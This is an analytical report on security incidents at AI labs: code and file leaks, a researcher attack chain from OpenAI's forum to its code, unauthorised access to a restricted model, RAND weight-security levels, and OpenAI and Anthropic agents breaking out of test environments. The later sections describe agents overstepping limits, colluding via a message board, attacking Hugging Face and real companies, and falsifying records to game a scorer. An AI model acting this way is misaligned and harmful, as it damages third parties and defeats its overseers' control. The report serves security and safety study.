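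Accounts differ on where the leaked code was. According to InfoQ and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the source map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. According to AkitaOnRails (2026), a programmer's blog, the code was in the map itself. If the first account is right, Anthropic made two mistakes, publishing the map and leaving the archive open to the public.

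Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a JavaScript tool it owns, which creates source maps by default. Some people suspected a known bug in Bun, but Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected a function Claude Code does not use.

A check of the finished package would have caught the file. npm lets a project list the files that may go into a package, or the kinds that must stay out, and has a trial mode that shows what a package would contain without publishing it. A build system can run such a check automatically and stop the release if it finds an unexpected file. Reviewing the source code would not have been enough, since the map did not exist until the build created it. Signatures and provenance would not have helped either, because the package came from the right publisher and build system.

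Copies of the leaked code spread across GitHub within hours. According to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, Anthropic issued more than 8,100 takedown requests but could not contain them.

The leak included Claude Code's harness, the software that tells the model how to use tools and limits what it may do, but not model weights. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, warned that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers work around safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a defence against malicious instructions is easier to get past if you know where the program applies it.

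Others thought the damage was small. Every user already had the compressed code on their computer, with the prompts in readable form, and outsiders had reverse-engineered parts of the tool before the leak. But the original names and comments make the half a million lines much quicker to understand. The leak probably helped attackers and competitors more by saving them time than by revealing anything they could never have found.

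The leaked code includes "Undercover Mode", which instructs Claude not to mention internal codenames or unreleased versions when it contributes to public projects. Model-layer safeguards like this one could not have prevented the leak, because they only affect what the model writes. The codenames were exposed by files that the build system put in the package.

The 2026 leak was apparently not the first of its kind. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025 and that Anthropic then removed it. InfoQ says that 2025 versions "reportedly" included source maps too, and that the 2026 leak was reportedly the third. Both articles appeared more than a year after the first exposure, and neither quotes Anthropic about it. An exposure in 2025 therefore seems likely, but the count of three is less certain.

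### Anthropic's public drafts

Less than a week before the Claude Code leak, a different publishing system exposed Anthropic's files. The company kept the text and images for its website in an outside supplier's content management system. Every uploaded file was public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had done so for many unpublished files. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve them without logging in.

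Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible. Many were old banners and logos. Others described a private retreat for chief executives and an unreleased model, Mythos, which a draft post presented as a serious new cybersecurity risk. Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune contacted it. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

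Making every upload private by default would have helped prevent this leak. An employee who forgot to change the setting would then have left a page missing from the website, which someone would soon notice, instead of exposing a secret. Checking software packages would not have helped, because these files never went through the build system. No model safeguard was involved either. Anthropic said the problem was unrelated to Claude or its other AI tools, and the outsiders who found the files did not need a model's help, though Nolan notes that AI coding tools make such searches easier.

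### Human error or security breach

Anthropic called the Claude Code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach," and said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. The distinction affects how a company needs to respond. After a breach such as the Axios or TanStack attack, a company must find out what else the intruder reached, shut them out and replace any credentials they may have taken. After a packaging mistake such as the Claude Code leak, there is no intruder to look for, and customers whose data was never exposed have no reason to change their passwords.

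The loss of secrecy is the same whether someone breaks in or the company publishes the files itself. Release controls exist partly to catch human error, so an error that gets through also reveals a weakness in the controls. Paz compared a good release process to a vault that takes several keys to open and said that Anthropic appeared to lack one. He suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the safeguards. Anthropic denied this, but the controls look worse if nobody bypassed them, because then the normal process let the source map through.

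"Not a security breach" is therefore fair in the sense that no intruder was involved, but the leak was still a security failure. The earlier exposure in 2025 strengthens that view, because a company can add an automatic check after its first packaging mistake. Anthropic promised measures to prevent another leak, but when InfoQ wrote about the case in April, the company had not publicly described any specific steps beyond withdrawing the affected versions.

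## Who can reach internal code and model weights

An attacker who can log in as an employee can do damage without tampering with any software, and how much depends on what the employee's account can open. Someone with access to internal code can read it, copy it and perhaps propose changes. Someone with access to a running model can send prompts and read the answers, but the model stays on the lab's servers, where the lab can monitor its use and close the account. Someone who has the weights can run and retrain the model anywhere, and the lab cannot take it back.

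An intruder can also learn about a lab's technology without reaching the systems where it builds its models. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information from a chat room where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and trains its models, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*, citing the New York Times. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public.

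### How people and programs get access

Large companies usually give each employee one main account, which a central identity system manages. With single sign-on, the employee logs in to this system once, perhaps with a password and a physical security key, and can then open many other services. The identity system issues each service a sign-in token, a piece of data that identifies the user and specifies what its holder may do. Anyone who steals the token can use it without the password or the key until it expires or the company cancels it.

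Single sign-on improves security by letting a company close one account instead of fifty when someone leaves, and require strong logins everywhere. But it also connects services of very different value. An office lunch-ordering site and a code repository may share an identity system. If a token from the lunch site also works on the repository, an intruder can move from one to the other, which is called lateral movement. The main defence is to issue tokens that work for only one service and allow only what that service needs.

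Employees add more connections themselves. A programmer might link a coding agent to GitHub so that it can read the company's code and propose changes. Anyone who takes over the agent's account can then do the same. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that researchers had found a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that exposed users' GitHub tokens. An attacker could have used the tokens to reach other repositories, particularly at companies that had given Codex broad permissions. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

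Some people with access do not work for the lab. Contractors who rate answers or test models need to use those models, sometimes before release, and often work on computers that the lab does not manage. Labs also rent many of their machines from cloud providers, whose administrators control the hardware. Encryption protects weights in storage, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by using processors that keep data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's administrator cannot easily read it.

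Some programs also have accounts that can access model weights. A training job, for example, reads and writes checkpoints around the clock without anyone approving each step. If the lab does not review code changes carefully, an intruder who can change the job's code may be able to use its permissions to copy the weights.

### From OpenAI's forum to its code

In July 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI started from OpenAI's public help forum and reached the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, describes a chain with three main steps:

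1. The forum ran on Discourse, a popular program for online discussion boards, which relied on an outside library to process some uploaded images. The installed version of the library had a known flaw. By uploading images, the researchers were able to run their own code on the forum's server and become its administrators.
2. People could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Because of a misconfiguration in OpenAI's sign-in system, the researchers could use the forum to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts.
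3. An employee had connected Codex to GitHub, so that employee's account gave access to OpenAI's internal repositories.

The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) explains that they had not labelled the change as a security fix, and it never reached the version that the forum used. The Axios attack had reached OpenAI because a workflow installed a new version too quickly, whereas this danger came from an old version. A policy of installing only labelled security fixes would not have removed it.

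To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository. They stopped there and did not steal source code, according to Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic's Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI*. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying the repository holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". A thief could have taken that code, and might also have read Slack messages and email, because employees can connect both to ChatGPT.

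The researchers did not report reaching any model weights. A proposed change also does not alter a product by itself, since a lab can require someone else to approve it first. But in the TanStack attack, an automated check ran code from a stranger's proposed change before anyone had approved it. A malicious change proposed at a lab could do similar damage if the build system ran it with too many permissions.

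Deutscher dates these events to June, but the researchers' own timeline has them starting on July 23 and gaining control of the forum early on July 25. They reported the problem to OpenAI a few hours later, then took over the employee accounts to show how serious it was. They had reached the repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, about 14 hours after the first report, and Discourse published a security advisory on July 28.

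OpenAI said it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. This suggests that the tokens had given more access than the forum needed. With narrower tokens, the researchers would still have controlled the forum, but probably not anyone's ChatGPT account.

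OpenAI paid the researchers a $6,500 bounty. The work was only partly authorised, although Financial Express calls it an authorised security assessment. In a comment that rootxharsh and colleagues include in their timeline, OpenAI says its bounty program explicitly excluded testing against the forum, and that it paid for the flaw on its own side. Discourse hosts the forum, so OpenAI had a good reason not to invite attacks on another company's servers. But the exclusion would have kept researchers who followed the rules from trying the first step, without stopping a real attacker.

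### How much Claude contributed

The researchers first used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which found that the image library was missing fixes but "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit," according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers ran an agent with the new model in a loop on their own copy of the forum software, and it produced a working attack within hours. They estimated that OpenAI and Discourse together took a few days of agent work and a few hours of human work.

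They also reported spending less than $3,000 on AI usage fees. That covers a two-month project on many companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta, so the OpenAI part must have cost less. It excludes pay for the three researchers, who already had considerable skill.

Trent argues that the headlines gave Claude too much credit, because people chose the target and OpenAI's sign-in system let them go from a forum to its code. This describes the second and third steps well, since they would have failed against a well-configured sign-in system whatever model the researchers used. But the researchers had looked at Discourse before and did not consider it an easy target, and they were stuck on the first step until Opus 5 came out. In a passage quoted by NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, they argue that software has long had "a kind of security through complexity",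 because few people had the expertise to attack it, and that AI is removing this protection.

Claude's safeguards did not stop the attack, and Anthropic may not have intended them to. According to the Wall Street Journal, the researchers had a "special version" of Claude for "qualified cybersecurity practitioners". The ordinary version's safeguards might have slowed down an attacker without this access, but a lab cannot count on every other developer's safeguards, or even its own, to protect it from such an attack. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a page about the wider project, credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Opus 5, and says that agents using such models cut the time needed for an attack to between one and three days. Once the researchers had the employee's account, Codex had no obvious reason to refuse a harmless code change from a user with permission to make it.

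Better monitoring could have helped. During the wider project, the researchers sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them. TechRadar quotes them as saying they know of only one company, Shopify, that detected the activity. Others may have noticed without telling them, but OpenAI fixed the flaw only after the researchers reported it.

### A contractor's login and Claude Mythos Preview

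Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and gave access only to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. A small group from a private Discord channel gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, as Bloomberg first reported.

One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They had learned the naming pattern from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The attackers had got into Mercor through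 the hijacked version of the open-source tool LiteLLM.

The contractor's login was genuine, so a stronger password or a security key would probably not have helped. The problem seems to have been what the account could open. Keeping a model's address secret is poor protection because people can guess it. If the server had checked every request against a list of accounts approved for Mythos, guessing the address would not have been enough to gain access.

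The group had access to a running model, and neither article reports that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. Anthropic said it had no indication that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised its own systems. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware says they did this to avoid detection. A classifier for dangerous prompts would have had nothing to flag, but comparing the accounts using Mythos with the list of approved partners each day might have exposed the group quickly. If the group had wanted help with a cyberattack, the model's trained refusals would still have applied, but its classifiers would have helped only if they covered the contractor's route. That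 coverage can't be assumed, because Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms until that same month.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Stealing weights usually takes more than either of these groups needed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND report in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out their security levels, is the best-known study of how someone might do it. It lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Some are familiar from ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials or compromising a supplier. Others involve breaking into a building, or bribing or threatening an employee. A few are specific to AI, such as querying a model many times to reconstruct it.

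Nevo and colleagues estimate how feasible each route would be for attackers of different strengths. This helps a lab avoid spending its whole security budget on defending against one kind of attack, since an employee with debts could still steal the weights from a lab with excellent network security.

The five security levels each correspond to a kind of attacker that the lab should probably be able to stop. RAND describes the size of a typical operation at each level:

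| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organized crime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
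| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Hacktron's work on OpenAI, which took three people and less than $3,000 in AI fees, would fall around SL2 on time and money. The researchers did not try to reach OpenAI's weights, and a lab can guard weights much better than code, so the work does not show that the weights were protected only to SL1. It does suggest that RAND's operation sizes need updating, because they measure an attacker mainly in people and money, and a small group can now get several days of skilled work from an agent for very little money. A much smaller team may now be as capable as ten professionals were in 2024.

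Nevo and colleagues thought labs could start on many improvements right away, such as reducing the number of people who can access weights. They expected protection against the most capable states (SL5) to take years of further investment. Some of that protection depends on equipment that labs could not buy off the shelf in 2024, including specialised hardware that would let people use a model while keeping its weights locked inside. A lab that waits to start this work until its models are dangerous enough to need SL5 will therefore be too late.

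These levels and time estimates rest on expert judgement, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed weight theft to test them against. A lab's claim to have reached a level is also hard to check, because a year without a known theft might mean that its security is good, that no serious attacker tried, or that the lab failed to detect a theft.

### Fewer copies and a second approval

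One of RAND's main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Labs tend to accumulate copies because researchers need checkpoints for experiments, evaluation staff need them for tests, and each data centre that serves customers needs the finished model.

Suppose a lab has 40 copies of Larch, and each has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. With five copies, it is about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and real risks are not independent, since one flaw might expose every copy. Keeping the model in a few central stores makes each one a more attractive target, but a lab can protect five stores much better than forty.

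Two-party authorization adds little protection for the remaining copies if the second person approves every request without reading it. If an employee uses a security key only when logging in each morning, a thief who later steals the sign-in token can make requests all day, so the lab should require the key again for each request.

The approval system is also a target. An administrator who can edit its rules might remove the requirement for a second approver, and an engineer who can change a training job might copy the weights without requesting access. A lab therefore has to apply the same two-person rule to changes to the approval system and to any program that can read the weights. A state with enough money might still defeat the rule by recruiting two employees.

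### How a bandwidth cap slows a theft

A limit on outbound data slows theft even after an intruder has got past the logins and approvals. At one megabyte per second, copying out Larch's two-terabyte file would take 23 days, though an intruder can shorten this considerably.

| Situation | Data to send | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, one exit | 2 TB | 1 MB/s | 23 days |
| Compressed file, one exit | 0.5 TB | 1 MB/s | 5.8 days |
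| Compressed file, four exits | 0.5 TB | 4 MB/s | 1.4 days |
| Compressed file, stricter cap on all exits together | 0.5 TB | 0.1 MB/s | 58 days |

Larch uses 16 bits for each weight. A thief could round each weight to 4 bits before sending it, which makes the file four times smaller and the stolen model somewhat worse. If the lab caps each of four network exits separately, the thief can send data through all four at once. The lab therefore has to cap the total across all exits and base that cap on the smallest copy worth stealing. If the lab needs two weeks to notice and stop a theft, the total can be at most 0.41 megabytes per second.

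A cap this low is practical for a research cluster, where most of the data can stay inside, but it is much harder to apply to a live product. If Larch gives a billion answers a day of about two kilobytes each, the answers alone come to two terabytes a day, as much as the whole weights file. The lab can still put the serving machines behind a gateway that lets out only answers, but then it has to make sure nobody hides pieces of the weights in those answers.

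If the lab enforces the cap in software, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to raise it. RAND recommends physical limits on the speed of the connection between the weights and the outside world, because nobody can raise those remotely.

None of this protects source code, which is too small. At 40 characters a line, the 512,000 lines that leaked from Claude Code would be about 20 megabytes and would take 20 seconds to upload at one megabyte per second. A cap would not have stopped the Mythos group either, because they only needed to exchange ordinary prompts and answers with the model. Without a strict cap, the size of a weights file is little obstacle to theft. The thieves who broke into Mercor allegedly took about four terabytes, twice the size of Larch.

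### Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures

Anthropic introduced several of these controls in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The security protections consisted of more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at skilled non-state attackers. They included two-party authorization for access to weights, stricter management of system changes, and allowlisting on employees' computers, which lets them run only company-approved programs.

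Allowlisting makes it harder for an intruder to install a new hacking tool. It may do less against malware that arrives inside a software package, as in the TanStack attack, because a programmer's computer already has approved tools that run code from packages. This is one reason for a lab to also control where packages come from and how old they must be.

ASL-3 also included preliminary limits on outbound data. Anthropic said that introducing them had forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to threats. This knowledge may be as useful as slowing down a theft, because a lab that does not know its normal traffic will struggle to recognise a theft, even a slow one.

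Because Anthropic's standard excludes insiders with access to the weights, it leaves out some of the attackers at SL3 on RAND's scale. It also excludes states that specifically target the company, so it is not designed to meet SL4 or SL5. Critics dispute whether Anthropic met even this standard.

The ASL-3 security standard addresses the theft of model weights. Anthropic could have fully met it in April 2026 and still have let a contractor's friends use Mythos, because the friends didn't need a copy of the weights to use it. A lab that wants to restrict a dangerous model to a few partners has to control every account that can prompt the model, including accounts the lab gives to other companies' staff.

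## Research environments where models run without product safeguards

Outsiders got into Mythos through a contractor's account, but an attack in July 2026 came from OpenAI's own models. During testing, the models got out of a research environment (the internal computers on which a lab trains and tests its models) and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack, and the models were running without most of the safeguards OpenAI puts around its products.

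### Why labs turn safeguards off

To find out whether Larch can write exploits, a lab has to run the model without the classifiers that block such work. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean either that Larch lacks the skill or that the classifiers blocked it. OpenAI turned them off for this reason in ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. Each task requires a model to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the limit of their ability.

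Training often runs without the product's safeguards too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and training makes behavior that earned a high score more likely. The lab may not have finished the model's safety training at this stage.

The lab then depends on isolation and monitoring. It runs each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the lab's other systems and, for many tasks, from the internet. Complete isolation is awkward because programming tasks often need outside software. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, so the company gave them access to a mirror, an internet-connected internal server that downloads software packages from public registries and keeps copies.

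Labs run these tests before release to find out what a model can do, so the sandbox has to contain a model whose ability to break out is still unknown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that labs run them many thousands of times.

Some safeguards can stay on without invalidating a test. A classifier that blocks exploits makes an exploit test useless, but an alarm that detects attacks on systems outside the test does not affect the score of a model that stays within it. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its main training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests in this incident.

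### From a note in May to an intrusion in July

The trouble began with a spreadsheet. On May 8, during training, an agent received a task that depended on files stored online, which it could not open without the internet. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to break into the mirror to get the files and failed, but it left a file of its own there. Other agents later used the mirror to leave each other messages. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

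| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in the mirror asking other agents for a missing file. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the mirror. Around this time, an internal team notices message activity and forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the mirror. |
| June 27 | An alert shows scanning inside the research network. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
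| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashes the mirror. Staff find signs of the takeover and take the mirror offline. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt mirror. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. |
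| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face, then the public. |

The decision on June 27 to let the run continue looks like the best missed chance to prevent the intrusion, which was still two weeks away. The staff on call already knew that agents in a hacking test were using the mirror as a message board and as a route to other machines. They let the run continue, possibly because scanning a network is normal behaviour for a model taking a hacking test. Stopping it would only have wasted some computing time and caused a delay.

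On July 5, OpenAI responded much as a company would to an ordinary break-in. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used, rebuilt the mirror and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog. The staff leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although other staff had noticed it in May and June. The rebuild erased the messages but did not change the models. The main model had trained while agents could reach the message board and the internet, and its agents soon looked for new routes. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror went online.

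OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its data. It learned of its own role after the alert on July 19, which was triggered by unusual use of accounts connected with the mirror. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

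At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to a private repository and triggered its build system, but nobody merged or released the change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and its report does not describe any agent reaching model weights.

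### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

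The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and thought the scoring program would also check how they got each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this program. OpenAI's version of it did not check how the flags were obtained, so submitting them would have earned full marks.

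Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. One agent held back from running unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

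Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found agents making small, obvious tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if the logs correctly recorded everything the agents' tools returned, including the false results.

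The investigators had six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from July 7 to 13. Their agreement excluded the earlier training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response, so their findings explain what the agents did better than why OpenAI failed to stop them.

### The case for blaming the infrastructure

The research environment had common security weaknesses. Many workloads shared one login for the mirror, and in May agents used it to exchange notes without exploiting any flaw. Separate logins with download-only permission would have made this harder, but they would not have been enough by themselves, because the agents found another way to leave messages after OpenAI removed the shared login.

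The agents could also reach the internet through the mirror, which was still connected, so cutting off the sandbox itself gave limited protection. A safer mirror would have no connection of its own and hold only packages that staff had already downloaded and checked, though researchers would have to wait whenever they needed a new one.

Separation inside the environment was also weak. Agents on unrelated tasks shared one mirror, and agents that took over a machine on July 19 then took control of the cluster behind the sandboxes. Agents had also replaced a trusted test file in the mirror's cache with their own, much as TanStack's attacker had altered a shared cache. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the replacement.

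These faults were more dangerous because the product's safeguards were missing. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its products' system prompt and harness could reduce the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also tested records of the incident with its auto-review system, which uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

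Better model safeguards would have made no difference in the Axios and TanStack attacks, but they could have helped a great deal at OpenAI, which had chosen a serving configuration without them.

But a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. Seven agents could not have done the work of 700, but only one needs to find a way out and tell the others. The number still joining could also have been much higher or lower than seven, because the agents influenced each other.

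OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors on this type of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if it leads to action, and the alert on June 27 led to none.

### The case for blaming the training

A well-behaved model would have stayed inside the sandbox even though it was badly built. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had been rewarded for going out of bounds. In one task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site didn't allow this. The agent explored the machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Training rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that rates of probing the surrounding systems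 and of serious unauthorised communication between agents rose over one training run.

The test then gave this model many tasks it could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to find and use the board.

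The number of impossible tasks may be higher. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. If that is right, models must have found the correct answers to some impossible tasks another way, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the view that training can cause this behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which models could earn a reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Another model simulated the outside world, so the results show what the trained model would try more than what it could have achieved.

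Flawed training tasks are also a failure of the release pipeline. Engineers write the tasks and the programs that score them, and somebody has to review both before training starts. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month because its teams were producing tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewards for cheating or broken instructions. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A bad training task can pass review just as a bad code change can, but its effects end up in the weights, where they are much harder to find and remove.

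Both explanations are needed, because the training explains why so many agents kept looking for a way out, while the infrastructure explains why they found one and why OpenAI let them continue for weeks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. A lab can improve its infrastructure sooner than its training, because it can disconnect a server in an afternoon but does not yet know how to train a model that reliably gives up on an impossible task. But the rebuilt mirror lasted less than two days against agents that kept searching for flaws. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

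### OpenAI's planned changes

OpenAI removed the mirror from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, so that a flaw in one should not give access to everything else. It is also developing a tool to stop tests across the company, selected by task or type of agent.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27 the default was to continue, and the run went on because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection, so a dangerous run should last no more than about an hour after detection. By comparison, the agents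 took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters.

OpenAI also plans to reward models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. By the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had begun encrypting checkpoints and requiring each model to pass an alignment test before anyone uses it internally.

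Much of this plan depends on the monitors' ability to follow a model's reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as reporting a substantial decrease in this ability for GPT-6 Astra. The stricter isolation will therefore matter more with newer models.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It announced these on July 30 as three incidents. In September it announced a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

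Nobody had to escape from anything in these cases. An outside company had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left an internet connection open. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and did not say which systems it was allowed to attack. The four incidents went as follows:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Four runs did this, and they reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
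- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the language Python. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
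- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to end its task.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even a rate that low can produce incidents at the scale labs operate, since OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July alone. Detection was also poor. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, and the two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

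In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." It thought Claude had reasonably mistaken the real internet for a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and also blamed the models for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

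The change came partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models at points in the original runs and edited what they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when it saw clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue if it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

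Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and this seems right, since the models used basic hacking techniques and an open connection. Product safeguards would also have helped. Later tests showed that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents in the July report. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. A monitor that looked only at network traffic could not have made that mistake, because it would not have had access to the reasoning.

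Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company-wide security effort it started in April did not properly cover tests, especially those run by outside companies. It now asks partners to check before each test that the sandbox is closed and the tasks can be solved. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access can turn out to be false.

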